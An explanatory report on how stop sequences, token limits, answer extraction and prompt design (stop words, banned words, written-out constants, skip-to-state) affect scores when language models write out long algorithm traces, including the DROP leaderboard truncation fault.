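# Stop Words, Skipped Steps and Repetition: Pitfalls in Testing Language Models on Long Outputs

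## What can go wrong when a model writes out a long procedure

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers, companies and governments test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmark questions need only a short reply, but some tests give the model a procedure, such as an algorithm for sorting a list, and ask it to write out every step without running any code. The answer may come after hundreds or thousands of lines. Whether testers get a correct answer depends on the model's ability and on their own choices: how much output they allow, which strings end it, how their instructions deal with repetition, and how their software looks for the answer.

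Most of the problems with long procedures appear even in a task small enough to check by eye. Suppose we ask a model to add 7, 5, 9, 4, 8 and 6 from left to right, write the running total after each addition, and finish with a line that begins "Answer:". A correct output contains six additions, from 0 + 7 = 7 to 33 + 6 = 39, and then "Answer: 39". A step-by-step record like this, with the values after each step, is called an execution trace. The state is the value of every variable at a given point. After the third addition, for example, the state consists of the running total, 21, and the model's position, three places into the list.

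### Writing one token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software picks one token, often the most probable, and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) writes this probability as $P(x_n \mid x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, where $x_n$ is the next token and $x_0$ to $x_{n-1}$ are the tokens before it.

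The formula is the same whether an earlier token came from the tester's prompt or from the model. Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, point out that a model can therefore use its own output as a scratchpad, and they compare this output to the memory tape of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Without outside tools, the model has no other scratchpad. To write "21 + 4 = 25" on the fourth line, it can look up the 21 at the end of the third.

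How badly does it need the written line? Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, answer from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. Within one run, information moves only upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on a later run. A long enough series of steps, each needing the result of the one before, has to pass through the text at some point. (Experimental designs that pass internal vectors from step to step escape this argument.)

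*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also provides some direct evidence. It used word problems of finite groups, which amount to tracking where a long series of shuffles leaves a set of objects. Small transformers that wrote out a chain of intermediate steps reached perfect accuracy at every input length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, also dropped to the baseline without their chain. These results cover only one class of problem, and a model may well add six small numbers without writing anything. But in a longer procedure, a missing line can leave out a value that later steps need.

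### How an output ends

The model can end its own output by producing an end-of-sequence token, a special token used only for this purpose. The serving software can also end the output, either because it has reached a token limit or because the model has written a stop sequence, a string the tester chose in advance. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, a prompt leads the model to write "Hello world", the tester has set "world" as a stop sequence, and the user receives "Hello". The software removes the stop sequence, so the returned text doesn't show where it was cut.

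Several papers call a stop sequence a "stop word". This report does not use the term's older meaning from search engines, where stop words are common words such as "the" that the engine ignores.

Models sometimes keep writing after finishing a task, and testers can use stop sequences to cut off this run-on output. Jojic and colleagues wrote prompts in which the worked example ended with the word END. The text versions of GPT often stopped after writing END, while the versions tuned for computer code tended to invent a new problem and work on it until they ran out of tokens. Both kinds stopped when END was set as a stop word.

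An output usually comes back with a label for how it ended, but some labels are more specific than others. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate labels for a natural end, a stop sequence and a token limit, and others for rarer endings such as a refusal, a tool call or a full context window (the most text the model can take in at once). OpenAI's reference for its completions interface lists "length" for the token limit but "stop" for both a natural end and a stop sequence, so a tester who logs only "stop" cannot tell whether the model had finished.

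Not all services keep to the limits they advertise. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI reports running several open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned cut-off responses well before the limit, while others enforced a lower limit than the one in the request. Stop sequences are not always available either. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 rejects the setting.

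### Types of model, and the software that tests them

Run-on output occurs mostly in base models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "base model" for the product of the first stage of training, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. A base model continues a document, and after one finished sum, a second sum is a plausible continuation. Developers then train the model further on example responses and human ratings. The resulting instruction-tuned model treats the prompt as a request and usually stops once it has replied.

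A reasoning model has had further training to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Korbak and colleagues note that this training mostly rewards the final answer, and shapes the chain only through its contribution to that answer. A reasoning model could do all six additions in its chain of thought and put a shortened version in the reply, which matters if the tester grades only the reply. These models also need room for long outputs. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. On rare occasions, a model repeated part of its response until it hit the limit.

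An evaluation harness is software that sends questions to a model, then collects and scores its outputs. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* explains that the research group built one because small implementation details often determine a score, so every model should be tested with the same inputs and code. For tasks with written answers, the model generates text until it meets a stopping condition. The harness then searches the text for the answer with a fixed pattern, such as "the number after 'Answer:'", and compares the result with the reference. Biderman and colleagues call this pattern matching highly imperfect because models format their answers differently. Unless testers publish their extraction code and the outputs, outsiders can hardly tell how much a score reflects correct answers and how much it reflects following the format.

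The effect of test settings on short questions is easy to exaggerate. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant with so few questions. A long trace gives such settings many more chances to affect the result, because the output can stop, skip a step or go wrong at any line.

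### Five faulty outputs for one sum

The table compares a correct output for the six-number task with five faulty ones. The last row applies to a harness that checks only the final answer.

| Step | Correct | Cut off | Run-on | Steps replaced by "..." | Wrong sum carried forward | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
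| 2 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| 3 | 12 + 9 = 21 | 12 + 9 = 21 | 12 + 9 = 21 | ... | 12 + 9 = 22 | 12 + 9 = 22 |
| 4 | 21 + 4 = 25 | 21 + 4 = 25 | 21 + 4 = 25 | | 22 + 4 = 26 | 21 + 4 = 25 |
| 5 | 25 + 8 = 33 | | 25 + 8 = 33 | | 26 + 8 = 34 | 25 + 8 = 33 |
| 6 | 33 + 6 = 39 | | 33 + 6 = 39 | 33 + 6 = 39 | 34 + 6 = 40 | 33 + 6 = 39 |
| End | Answer: 39 | | Answer: 39, then a new list and "Answer: 25" | Answer: 39 | Answer: 40 | Answer: 39 |
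| Score | Right | Wrong | Depends on the harness | Right | Wrong | Right |

All four lines of the cut-off output are correct, but it scores zero because it is incomplete, and a model that cannot add would get the same score. The output may have reached a token limit, or the model may have produced a stop sequence, such as a blank line after the fourth addition. Cutting an output off before the model has finished is called truncation, and it has caused errors on public leaderboards.

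In the run-on output, the model did the whole task correctly and then made up another list, so its score depends on the extraction rule. A harness that takes the first "Answer:" line extracts 39, while one that takes the last extracts 25 and records a failure. A stop sequence would prevent this but might truncate other outputs.

The output with the three dots passes, but the final answer doesn't show whether the network worked out the intermediate totals internally or guessed the 33. The dots at least show that steps are missing. If the model had gone straight from the second addition to the sixth without them, that would be a silent omission, a required step left out with no notice. Whether skipping steps counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the test. If the tester wants to know whether the model can follow a procedure exactly, the output fails even though the sum is correct. If the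 tester only needs the sum, the missing steps don't matter. Some prompt writers try to prevent such gaps by banning words like "repeat".

The output that carries a wrong sum forward also scores zero, although it contains only one mistake. Its third line should end in 21, and each of the three later additions is correct for the total it started from. An output with six wrong additions would get the same score. The part of a trace before its first error is called the correct prefix, and here it is two steps long.

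In the last column, the third line wrongly gives 22, but the fourth line starts from the correct value, 21, so the error doesn't affect the answer and the output gets full marks. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as they would if the fourth line read "22 + 4 = 25". Korbak and colleagues describe written reasoning as an incomplete representation of what a model computes, and a line that the next line doesn't use fits that description.

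### What a low score can hide

Elicitation means using prompts, settings and tools to get a model to show what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several responses, and software that guides the model through repeated attempts. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. Under-elicitation happens when a model scores below its real ability because of how the testers set up the test.

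If a test fails to draw out a model's full ability, anyone who takes the score as a measure of that ability will conclude that the model cannot do something it can. This mistake is worse when judging risk, because a developer who treats the score as an upper bound may release a dangerous model with too little protection. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) instead treats a test result as a lower bound, so safety measures must guard against at least the abilities the test demonstrated, and nobody knows how much further they need to go.

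The size of the token budget can have a large effect. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it measured gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million. The agents in these tests use tools, so the figures do not apply to sums worked by hand, but they show that a limit can hide ability. A limit can still be a sensible choice. For one group of tasks, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens because success rates without it are too high for its method of comparing models, and it states that the cap understates what models can do. Leaving such choices out of a paper is a problem because, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about ability that omits the elicitation is really a claim about one test configuration.

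METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote guidelines for deciding which failures to blame on the set-up. They separate "spurious" failures, which a small fix would remove, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. Wrong token limits are spurious, and so is "laziness", where a model does part of a task and leaves the rest to someone else. METR advises evaluators to correct the problem and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. Trouble with mental arithmetic is real if the task gives the model no way to avoid it. A tester following this advice would therefore rerun the cut-off sum but count the carried error as a failure. Some cases fall in between, such as when a model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, since that habit helps on some tasks and hurts on others. METR describes the scheme as informed guesswork that it has not tested by experiment.

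Under the guidelines, evaluators should also read every test run that scored below the maximum and write down why. They would find the truncated sum and the carried error this way, and the run-on too if the harness had marked it wrong. They would miss the three dots and the stray 22, because both outputs scored full marks. To find those, a tester has to check each line against a reference executor, an ordinary program that runs the same procedure and supplies the correct value at every step.

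## Prompt recipes that use stop words, banned words and written-out constants

Testers can check a model's output for missing steps, or they can write the prompt so that the model is less likely to skip any. Jojic and colleagues tried the second approach in March 2023, giving the model worked examples to imitate. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues replaced the worked examples with detailed written instructions in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2024). Both recipes use stop words, and the later one also bans certain words and writes constants out as numbers.

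Hattie Zhou and colleagues had already introduced "algorithmic prompting" in 2022. Their prompts work through an algorithm such as column addition and explain every operation, including the carries, so that the model has little to guess. Most other reasoning prompts at the time showed a small, fixed number of steps. An algorithm with loops is harder because the number of steps depends on the input and the model has to detect when it has finished.

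### One bubble-sort example in two formats

Bubble sort goes through a list from left to right, compares neighbouring items and swaps any pair in the wrong order. It repeats this until a pass needs no swaps. GPT models could already sort short lists directly, so Jojic and colleagues asked for the number of swaps, which is much harder to guess. They made a test set of 100 lists, each with five different digits.

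Their first prompt contains a single worked example, for the list 2, 3, 1, 5. After each comparison it repeats the full state: the current list, the number of swaps, and a flag for whether the current pass has made a swap. In the second comparison, for example, 3 < 1 is false, so the prompt sets the flag to true, raises the swap count to one, swaps the two numbers, and writes a new state line with the list 2, 1, 3, 5. The example takes three passes and ends with the sorted list, the number of swaps (two) and the words "END OF EXECUTION". A new list follows, and the model continues in the same format. It cannot copy the length of the example, because the example has three comparisons in each pass, while a list of five digits needs four, and the test lists needed two to five passes.

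The researchers also recommend putting the reason for an action before the action. They write "Because 4<2 is false we swap 4 and 2" rather than "We now swap 4 and 2 because 2<4". A model writes from left to right, so the second version commits it to the swap before it has written the comparison. In the first version, it writes "false" and then only has to continue a familiar pattern. Familiar patterns can also mislead the model. In an experiment with the comparison 2 < 1, a run of similar lines containing "true" made it more likely to write "true" again.

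The stop word, END, comes from the end of the worked example and kept the code-tuned models from going on to a new problem. The exact string matters because the bubble-sort prompt also uses the markers "EndPrep" and "EndState", so the stop word "End" would cut the output off before the first comparison. END in capitals cuts it off after the answer, which consists of the sorted list and the number of swaps.

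A stop word doesn't help if the model never generates it. Jojic and colleagues wrote a prompt for puzzles about the order of five objects, but its procedure had a fault and could loop forever. When that happened, the model ran out of tokens, and the researchers used its answer from after the fourth round. Under this rule, the model solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 32% for the best earlier GPT-3 result. A test harness that accepted only finished outputs could have given a lower score for the same text.

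With the first bubble-sort prompt, the model gave the right number of swaps for 74% of the lists. Jojic and colleagues then put the same example, 2, 3, 1, 5, in a second format, and the model got 100%. The best ordinary prompt reached 27%, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored 23%. The second format has a more complete state, which the researchers recommend in general, and includes the model's position in the list and the number of pairs. But they also reworded the comparisons. The first prompt also has small irregularities, such as a missing "set" in one line, and the researchers warn that wording, punctuation and even spacing should stay the same throughout. The 26-point gain should therefore be attributed to the new format as a whole.

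Anyone who tried only the first format would have concluded that the model miscounts about a quarter of the time. Jojic and colleagues note that when one model outscores another, perhaps nobody has yet found the right prompt for the lower-scoring one. They suggest that some hard benchmark tasks may be better tests of prompt engineers than of models.

### Prompts made of fragments, and skip-to-state

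Another of their bubble-sort prompts contains no complete example. It starts with the first three state changes for 2, 3, 1, 5 and breaks off mid-sentence. Six fragments from other lists follow, each showing a single state change. Six are enough to cover every case in bubble sort. Four cases are comparisons, where the pair is in the right or wrong order and the flag is on or off, and two are ends of passes, with the flag on or off. The model joined these pieces into a full execution for a new list. Such a prompt is shorter for the variety it covers, but the model might respond with more disconnected fragments. The researchers avoided this by starting the first fragment at the beginning of a problem.

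If every state line contains all the values that the next step needs, the model can do without the older lines. Jojic and colleagues used this in a method called skip-to-state. They marked each state with an opening and a closing tag, and set the closing tag as a stop sequence. The model wrote one step, printed the new state and stopped. This interruption would ruin an ordinary test, but here it was deliberate. The researchers' software then discarded the text between the original prompt and the new state, and called the model again with only the prompt and that state. This repeated until the procedure was finished.

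The context stays about the same length however many steps the procedure takes, so a long run no longer has to fit within the token limit. It also contains fewer accidental patterns from the model's earlier output. Skip-to-state keeps the one part that the next step depends on, unlike the group-theory experiments, which erased the whole chain of steps.

Skip-to-state slightly lowered accuracy on bubble sort. The format that had scored 100% with its full text dropped to 95%, while prompts made of fragments averaged 97% to 99%. The researchers tried five randomly generated prompts for each number of fragments, and at least one of the five reached 100% for each number. Different prompts failed on different lists, so combining the answers of several prompts also gave 100%. A score obtained with skip-to-state measures the model together with the software that manages its memory. The method also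 leaves the model no earlier correct line to consult once a wrong value gets into the state.

### GPT-4 shows only some of the steps

Skip-to-state made a bigger difference on a problem with a larger state. The longest common subsequence of two strings is the longest series of symbols that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "bccba" and "ccaa" it is "cca", of length 3. The standard algorithm fills in a table with a cell for every pair of symbols, computing each cell from earlier ones. If the model writes the whole table after every step, it soon runs out of tokens.

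To get a worked example for this algorithm, Jojic and colleagues used a prompt to teach the model a small programming language, then had it execute the algorithm in that language for the strings "TA" and "ATA". They checked the trace and used it as the example for new inputs. With skip-to-state, the model (code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model tuned on code) found the right length for 93% of 100 pairs with at most six symbols per string. On the longer pairs in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, it was right for only 28%. For most of those pairs, even a single state was too large for the token limit.

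The researchers gave the short pairs to the newly released GPT-4 with two simpler prompts. The first asked it to show Python code for the algorithm, execute the code and report the length. GPT-4 was right 49% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 44%. The second prompt also asked for the intermediate steps, which raised accuracy to 69%, but GPT-4 did not show the steps consistently. For one pair of strings it printed the table only at the start and end, and for another it printed several, but not all, of the steps in between. The prompts for these two pairs differed only in the strings. The temperature was set to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token, and random sampling cannot explain the difference.

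The 93% and 69% figures are not a fair comparison of the models, because the older one had a detailed worked example and software to manage its state, while GPT-4 had a short request. Jojic and colleagues did not report a run of GPT-4 with the full method, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's deficit came from the model rather than the prompt.

### A binary-search prompt, line by line

Zheng and colleagues wanted a model to run an algorithm from written instructions, without a worked example and without deleting earlier text. They wrote a short prompt for binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the number.

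The first line of the prompt contains a request to execute the instructions step by step, followed by "Do not jump steps" and "Do not stop before completion". The prompt then lists each value with its position, as A[0] = 4, A[1] = 5, A[2] = 7, up to A[8] = 18. It sets the length n to 9 and the target x to 18. The variables l and r mark the two ends of the part still to search, and start at 0 and 8.

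Three numbered steps follow. In Step 1, the model calculates the middle position, mid = l + (r − l) // 2, where // means division without the remainder, and prints l, r and mid. In Step 2, it compares A[mid] with x. If they are equal, it returns mid and halts. If A[mid] is too small, it sets l to mid + 1, and if A[mid] is too large, it sets r to mid − 1. In Step 3, it checks whether l is still no greater than r. If so, it goes back to Step 1. Otherwise, it returns −1, meaning the number is not in the list, and halts.

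A dividing line separates these instructions from a sentence announcing that the computation follows, with its lines numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The researchers also supply the first step of the computation. GPT-4's trace for this list has eleven lines and makes four rounds:

| Round | l | r | mid | A[mid] | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 13 | Too small, so l becomes 5 |
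| 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 15 | Too small, so l becomes 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 17 | Too small, so l becomes 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 18 | Equal to the target, so the model returns 8 |

Zheng and colleagues give a reason for most of these features. The line numbers separate the step the model is working on from the steps it has finished. The first step is there to stop the model from rephrasing the instructions without carrying them out. Phrases such as "go back to Step 1" replace loops. When a computer runs a program, other software works out which line comes next, but here the prompt writers have done that in advance. Because each value has its position written next to it, the model can find A[6] by looking for the string "A[6]" instead of counting to the seventh item in a plain list.

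In other prompts in the paper, the researchers ask for the reasoning before the result, as Jojic and colleagues do. For example, the model prints two brackets before deciding whether they match. In some of the graph algorithms, it tests whether two numbers are equal by printing their difference and checking whether it is zero. The researchers use this subtraction to discourage guessing and compare it to what a processor does. They also advise against using one word in two senses. Three of the longer prompts include a reminder that the number after 59 is 60.

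These recipes are meant to make each next token obvious. The researchers ran every model at temperature 0, and they point out that if the correct token always has a probability above 50%, the software will pick it every time and the whole output will be right. This only helps if the prompt pushes every correct token above 50%, including in the middle of a hard calculation.

### Constants written out as numbers

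Constant substitution follows the same reasoning as the numbered list positions. In the insertion sort prompt, the model returns to Step 1 "if i < 4", whereas a general description would have "if i < n". The model then doesn't have to look back through the prompt to find that n is 4. In principle, Zheng and colleagues did this wherever a variable kept the same value throughout. The binary-search prompt has no such limit to replace; it sets n to 9 but never uses it. The prompt for depth-first search, which explores a graph, still contains "range(N)" without giving a value for N, and GPT-4 supplied the value 6 itself. The prompt for finding the smallest number in a list doesn't number the list positions, although the list never changes.

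A prompt with fixed numbers fits only one size of input, so its writers have to change the numbers for each new size and can make mistakes. The prompt for the longest common subsequence contains such a mistake. The strings in the printed example have five and four symbols, so the column number j should run from 1 to 4. Under Step 5, the model should stay in the row if j is at most 4 and move to the next row if j is greater than 5. Neither rule covers j = 5, which comes up at the end of every row. The rule for the rows has the same gap at i = 6. GPT-4 moved on each time anyway, filled in all 20 cells and got the correct length, 3.

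The prompt for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, contains a more serious error. Step 2.6 sets a counter v to 0, and Step 2.6.1 sends the model back to Step 2.6 when v reaches 4. If the model followed this exactly, it would reset v and repeat the loop forever. The almost identical prompt for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, sends the model to Step 2.7 instead, so the Prim prompt probably has a misprint. In its trace for Prim's algorithm, GPT-4 wrote that it was going to Step 2.7, and it finished the task.

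These repairs complicate the claim that GPT-4 executes the instructions. It may have detected that the text made no sense as written, or it may have relied on what it learned about these famous algorithms in training. Zheng and colleagues cite their randomly generated inputs as evidence against memorisation. Random inputs make memorised answers unlikely, but the model could still have learned the usual steps of Prim's algorithm. Correcting an obvious misprint is helpful in ordinary use, but in a test of whether a model follows a procedure exactly, it is a departure from the procedure that is marked as a success when the score is based on the final answer.

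The sample traces also need caution. The prompt for Dijkstra's algorithm gives one distance in the network as 4, but the trace printed below it uses 3. Two other distances differ in the same way. The values in the trace agree with one another, so it probably belongs to another input and was printed under the wrong prompt, although GPT-4 may have misread three numbers instead.

### "Halt" as a stop word

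Zheng and colleagues describe using a stop word for only one task, checking whether a series of brackets is valid. In a valid series, every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The model keeps a list of open brackets and removes each one when it finds the matching closing bracket. At the first mismatch, the model must print "Invalid" and halt. The researchers made "halt" the stop word because models, especially GPT-3.5, sometimes carried on after finding the error. They chose this word so that the prompt would accurately describe what happens when the model writes it.

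The stop word also prevents extra text after "Invalid", which could make a correct answer count as wrong because Zheng and colleagues require the value in the last line to be exactly right. But a common verb like "halt" is a riskier stop word than END in capitals. If a model began by restating the rules, it would write "print 'Invalid' and halt", and the software would cut it off before it had checked any brackets. Supplying the first step of the computation makes this less likely.

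The binary-search prompt also contains the word "halt", but it was probably not a stop word there. GPT-4's printed trace ends with "halt" followed by a full stop, which the model could not have added if the software had stopped generation at that word.

### The ban on "...", "Repeat" and "Continue"

Zheng and colleagues banned words such as "...", "Repeat" and "Continue" to discourage models from skipping steps as outputs became longer and more repetitive. They believe such words can lead to missing or incomplete steps, and so to a wrong answer.

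The researchers may have banned the words either by telling the model not to use them or by blocking the tokens so that the software never picked them. The prompts in the appendix suggest they used an instruction. The prompt for the longest common subsequence calls "Continue this process" and "Repeat Steps" lazy shortcuts, prohibits them, and warns that too little computation would give a wrong answer. It does not mention the three dots.

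The ban was also much less widespread than the description suggests. Among 22 of the printed algorithm prompts, only the one for longest common subsequence includes this sentence. Nearly all the others have just the general command not to jump steps, and the prompt for optimal binary search trees lacks even that. So GPT-4's accuracy on most of these algorithms didn't depend on a written ban.

Several prompts use "continue", one of the banned words. In the bracket task, the instruction for a matching pair is "If yes, continue", and the prompts for bubble sort and for finding the smallest number use the word in the same way. In its trace for depth-first search, GPT-4 writes "continue" dozens of times, usually after checking a pair of points that needs no action, so the researchers cannot have blocked the token in that task. In programming, "continue" is the normal command for moving on to the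 next round of a loop. Banning the word would block "continue this process until the end", which skips all the remaining steps, but it would also block "continue" when a model writes it after checking an item.

The longest common subsequence is the task on which Jojic and colleagues had seen GPT-4 leave out steps, which may be why Zheng and colleagues included the ban there, though they do not give this reason. With the ban in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote out every cell of the table in 47 numbered lines. But it also wrote 206 numbered lines for the Bellman-Ford algorithm, another method for finding shortest paths, without any such ban. Nearly half of that trace is a final pass over the network in which no distance changes. Skipped steps might be expected there, but GPT-4 did not skip any. These are single examples chosen for publication, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would skip steps with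 or without the ban. Later studies have tested such instructions more directly.

An ellipsis in the prompt seems to have a limited effect on accuracy. For their own version of the bracket task, Jojic and colleagues replaced ten steps of a worked example with an ellipsis. The model got 91% right, compared with 96% for the complete example. They do not report whether the model skipped steps in its own output.

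### What the written instructions achieved

Zheng and colleagues took 26 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and made ten random inputs for each. They tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 once on each input. The inputs were small, with lists of nine or ten items for algorithms with one simple loop and four or five for most of the others. For comparison, they also gave each model the same inputs with a Python program in place of the written instructions.

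GPT-4 got all 260 answers right with the written instructions but averaged 65.4% with the Python programs. With Python, it scored 100% on seven of the algorithms and 0% on two, one that finds strongly connected components and Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra work of interpreting the code, since the model has to figure out for itself which line comes next. Binary search was one of the seven. GPT-4 found the right position in all ten lists from the program alone, so the recipe in the prompt described above could not have improved its score.

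Ten inputs per algorithm are too few to establish a success rate of 100%. A model with a true success rate $p$ gets all ten right with probability $p^{10}$. For $p = 0.7$ this is about 0.028, so a perfect score on a single algorithm is just about compatible with a true rate near 70%. The perfect score across all 26 algorithms is much stronger evidence. If GPT-4's average success rate over them were 98.6%, it would get all 260 inputs right less than 3% of the time. Its true average on inputs of this kind is therefore probably higher than 98.6%, even if its success rate on one or two of the algorithms is lower than the perfect scores suggest.

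The researchers also ran the two tasks that Jojic and colleagues had used, with many more inputs. On 1,000 bracket problems, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 both scored 100%, compared with 96% for the earlier method. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The results for the longest common subsequence put the two recipes side by side, on 100 pairs with at most six symbols per string:

| Model | Prompt | Correct answers |
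|---|---|---|
| No model | Always guess the most common answer | 44% |
| GPT-4 | Request to show and execute the code (2023) | 49% |
| GPT-4 | The same, with intermediate steps (2023) | 69% |
| code-davinci-002 | Worked example with skip-to-state (2023) | 93% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Written instructions (2024) | 38% |
| text-davinci-003 | Written instructions (2024) | 71% |
| GPT-4 | Written instructions (2024) | 100% |

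GPT-4's score rose from 69% to 100%. Zheng and colleagues used the March 2023 version, and Jojic and colleagues ran their test that same month, so a better model is unlikely to explain the rise. This is a clear case of under-elicitation, since the early prompts missed almost a third of what the model could do on this task. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below chance with the same instructions, so they were not enough for every model.

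The written instructions may even have made results worse in some cases. On bubble sort, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60% with the written instructions and 100% with Python. It scored 50% against 80% on insertion sort, and 70% against 90% on quicksort. On heapsort, text-davinci-003 scored 20% with the written instructions and 70% with Python. Each figure rests on ten inputs. For bubble sort, the two prompts gave different results on four inputs, all in favour of Python. If the prompts were equally good, four such differences would all point the same way one time in eight, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a recipe developed around a strong model will help a weaker one. GPT-4 had also helped to draft some of the prompts, which the researchers then corrected by hand.

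A token limit also affects the comparison between models. GPT-4 had a context window of 8,000 tokens, twice the size of the older models', to hold both the prompt and the output. The older models scored zero on many of the graph algorithms, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller window. Detailed instructions take up some of the window and lead to longer traces, so some of these zeros may come from truncation, though the final scores do not show how many.

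The recipe did not help with difficult arithmetic. The researchers set four more tasks that need long decimal multiplications, divisions or trigonometric functions: fitting a line to data, a Fourier transform, and two methods for finding the outline of a set of points. All three models scored 0%, even though answers within 0.1 of the correct value counted as right. GPT-4 followed the instructions, but when it could not do a calculation, it guessed a number and continued as if the guess were correct. The models had no calculator, so this would be a real failure under METR's guidelines.

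### Which device made the difference?

The comparison with Python doesn't show which part of the written instructions helped, because it replaces the whole set at once. The written version has explicit jumps between steps, reasoning before results, constants as numbers and, in at least one case, a word ban. Any of these, or several together, could have caused the improvement from 65.4% to 100%. For GPT-4, the explicit jumps seem the most likely cause, since the researchers blame the poor results with Python on the difficulty of finding the next line, but they didn't test the jumps separately.

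Some of the devices may not have been part of the comparison. Zheng and colleagues say they replaced only the instructions and left the input data unchanged. If they mean this literally, the lists with a position next to every value appeared in both versions and did not cause the gap between the two scores. The comparison may also have excluded the stop word, because the bracket task that uses it is not one of the 26 algorithms.

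For some of the algorithms, the results show that GPT-4 needed something better than bare Python code, but the researchers regard them as proof that their method is necessary. To test the word ban, they would have had to run the longest common subsequence prompt on the same strings with and without the sentence that imposes it. The same comparison would be needed for "i < 4" and "i < n". Ten inputs would be too few. If removing a device lowered the true success rate from 100% to 90%, the model would still get all ten right about a third of the time, and the researchers would see no difference.

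## Public leaderboards where stop sequences cut off correct answers

The model was meant to write the stop words in the prompt recipes, END and "halt", only when it had finished. Two benchmarks on a well-known public leaderboard instead used single punctuation marks, a full stop and a colon. When a model wrote one of these marks in the middle of an answer, the software cut the answer off there.

### DROP and the full stop in 12.25

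In late 2023, the model-hosting company Hugging Face added three benchmarks to its *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of open-weight models. One was DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), in which a model reads a paragraph and answers a question that requires counting, sorting or similar work. Its F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Models that did well on the leaderboard's four original benchmarks should also have done well on DROP. A few did, but the overwhelming majority scored below 10 out of 100.

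The harness ended each output at the first full stop, which is the same character as a decimal point. If the correct answer was 12.25 and a model began to write it, the harness stopped the model at the decimal point and returned "12". Zeno, a team that helped with the investigation, examined five models closely and found no correct result on any answer with a decimal point.

The same setting also let models write too much. The prompt contained several worked examples, and good models copied their layout of an answer, a blank line, and a new passage. In one case the reference answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", two line breaks, and "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". No full stop came after the 10, so the model kept writing, probably until the invented sentence ended. The harness scored the answer and the new passage together. Good models that wrote long outputs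 therefore got lower scores than some weaker ones.

### A second fault, in the comparison of numbers

Hugging Face first noticed a different problem. Before comparing two answers, the scoring code puts them into a standard form, so that "10" and "10.0" count as the same number. This is what happened to the output above:

| Step | Model's output | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text at spaces and certain other characters | The first piece is "10", two line breaks and "Passage:" | "10" |
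| Remove punctuation | "10", two line breaks and "Passage" | "10" |
| Convert numbers to a standard form | No change, because the piece is not a number | "10.0" |
| Tidy up the spacing and collect the words | "10", "passage", "2011.0", "census" and others | "10.0" |

The code did not split the text at line breaks, so "10" was still attached to "Passage" during the step that would have converted it to "10.0". The two were separated only after that step, which left "10" unconverted. The scoring code treats "10" and "10.0" as different words, so a correct answer scored zero.

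A short calculation separates the two faults. Let $P$ be the share of the output's words that match the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Hugging Face lists seven words for this output. Fixing only the number conversion would have made one of them match, giving $P = 1/7$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.25$, and raising the score from 0 to 25 out of 100. Stopping at the first line break would have raised it to 100, since the output would have been just "10". For 12.25, only the stop sequence lowered the score.

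To test the line break as a stop sequence, Hugging Face cut each saved output at its first line break and recalculated the scores, which then agreed well with the other benchmarks. But this also removed the line breaks that had disrupted the number conversion, so we can't tell from the better agreement how much each fault had harmed scores across the leaderboard.

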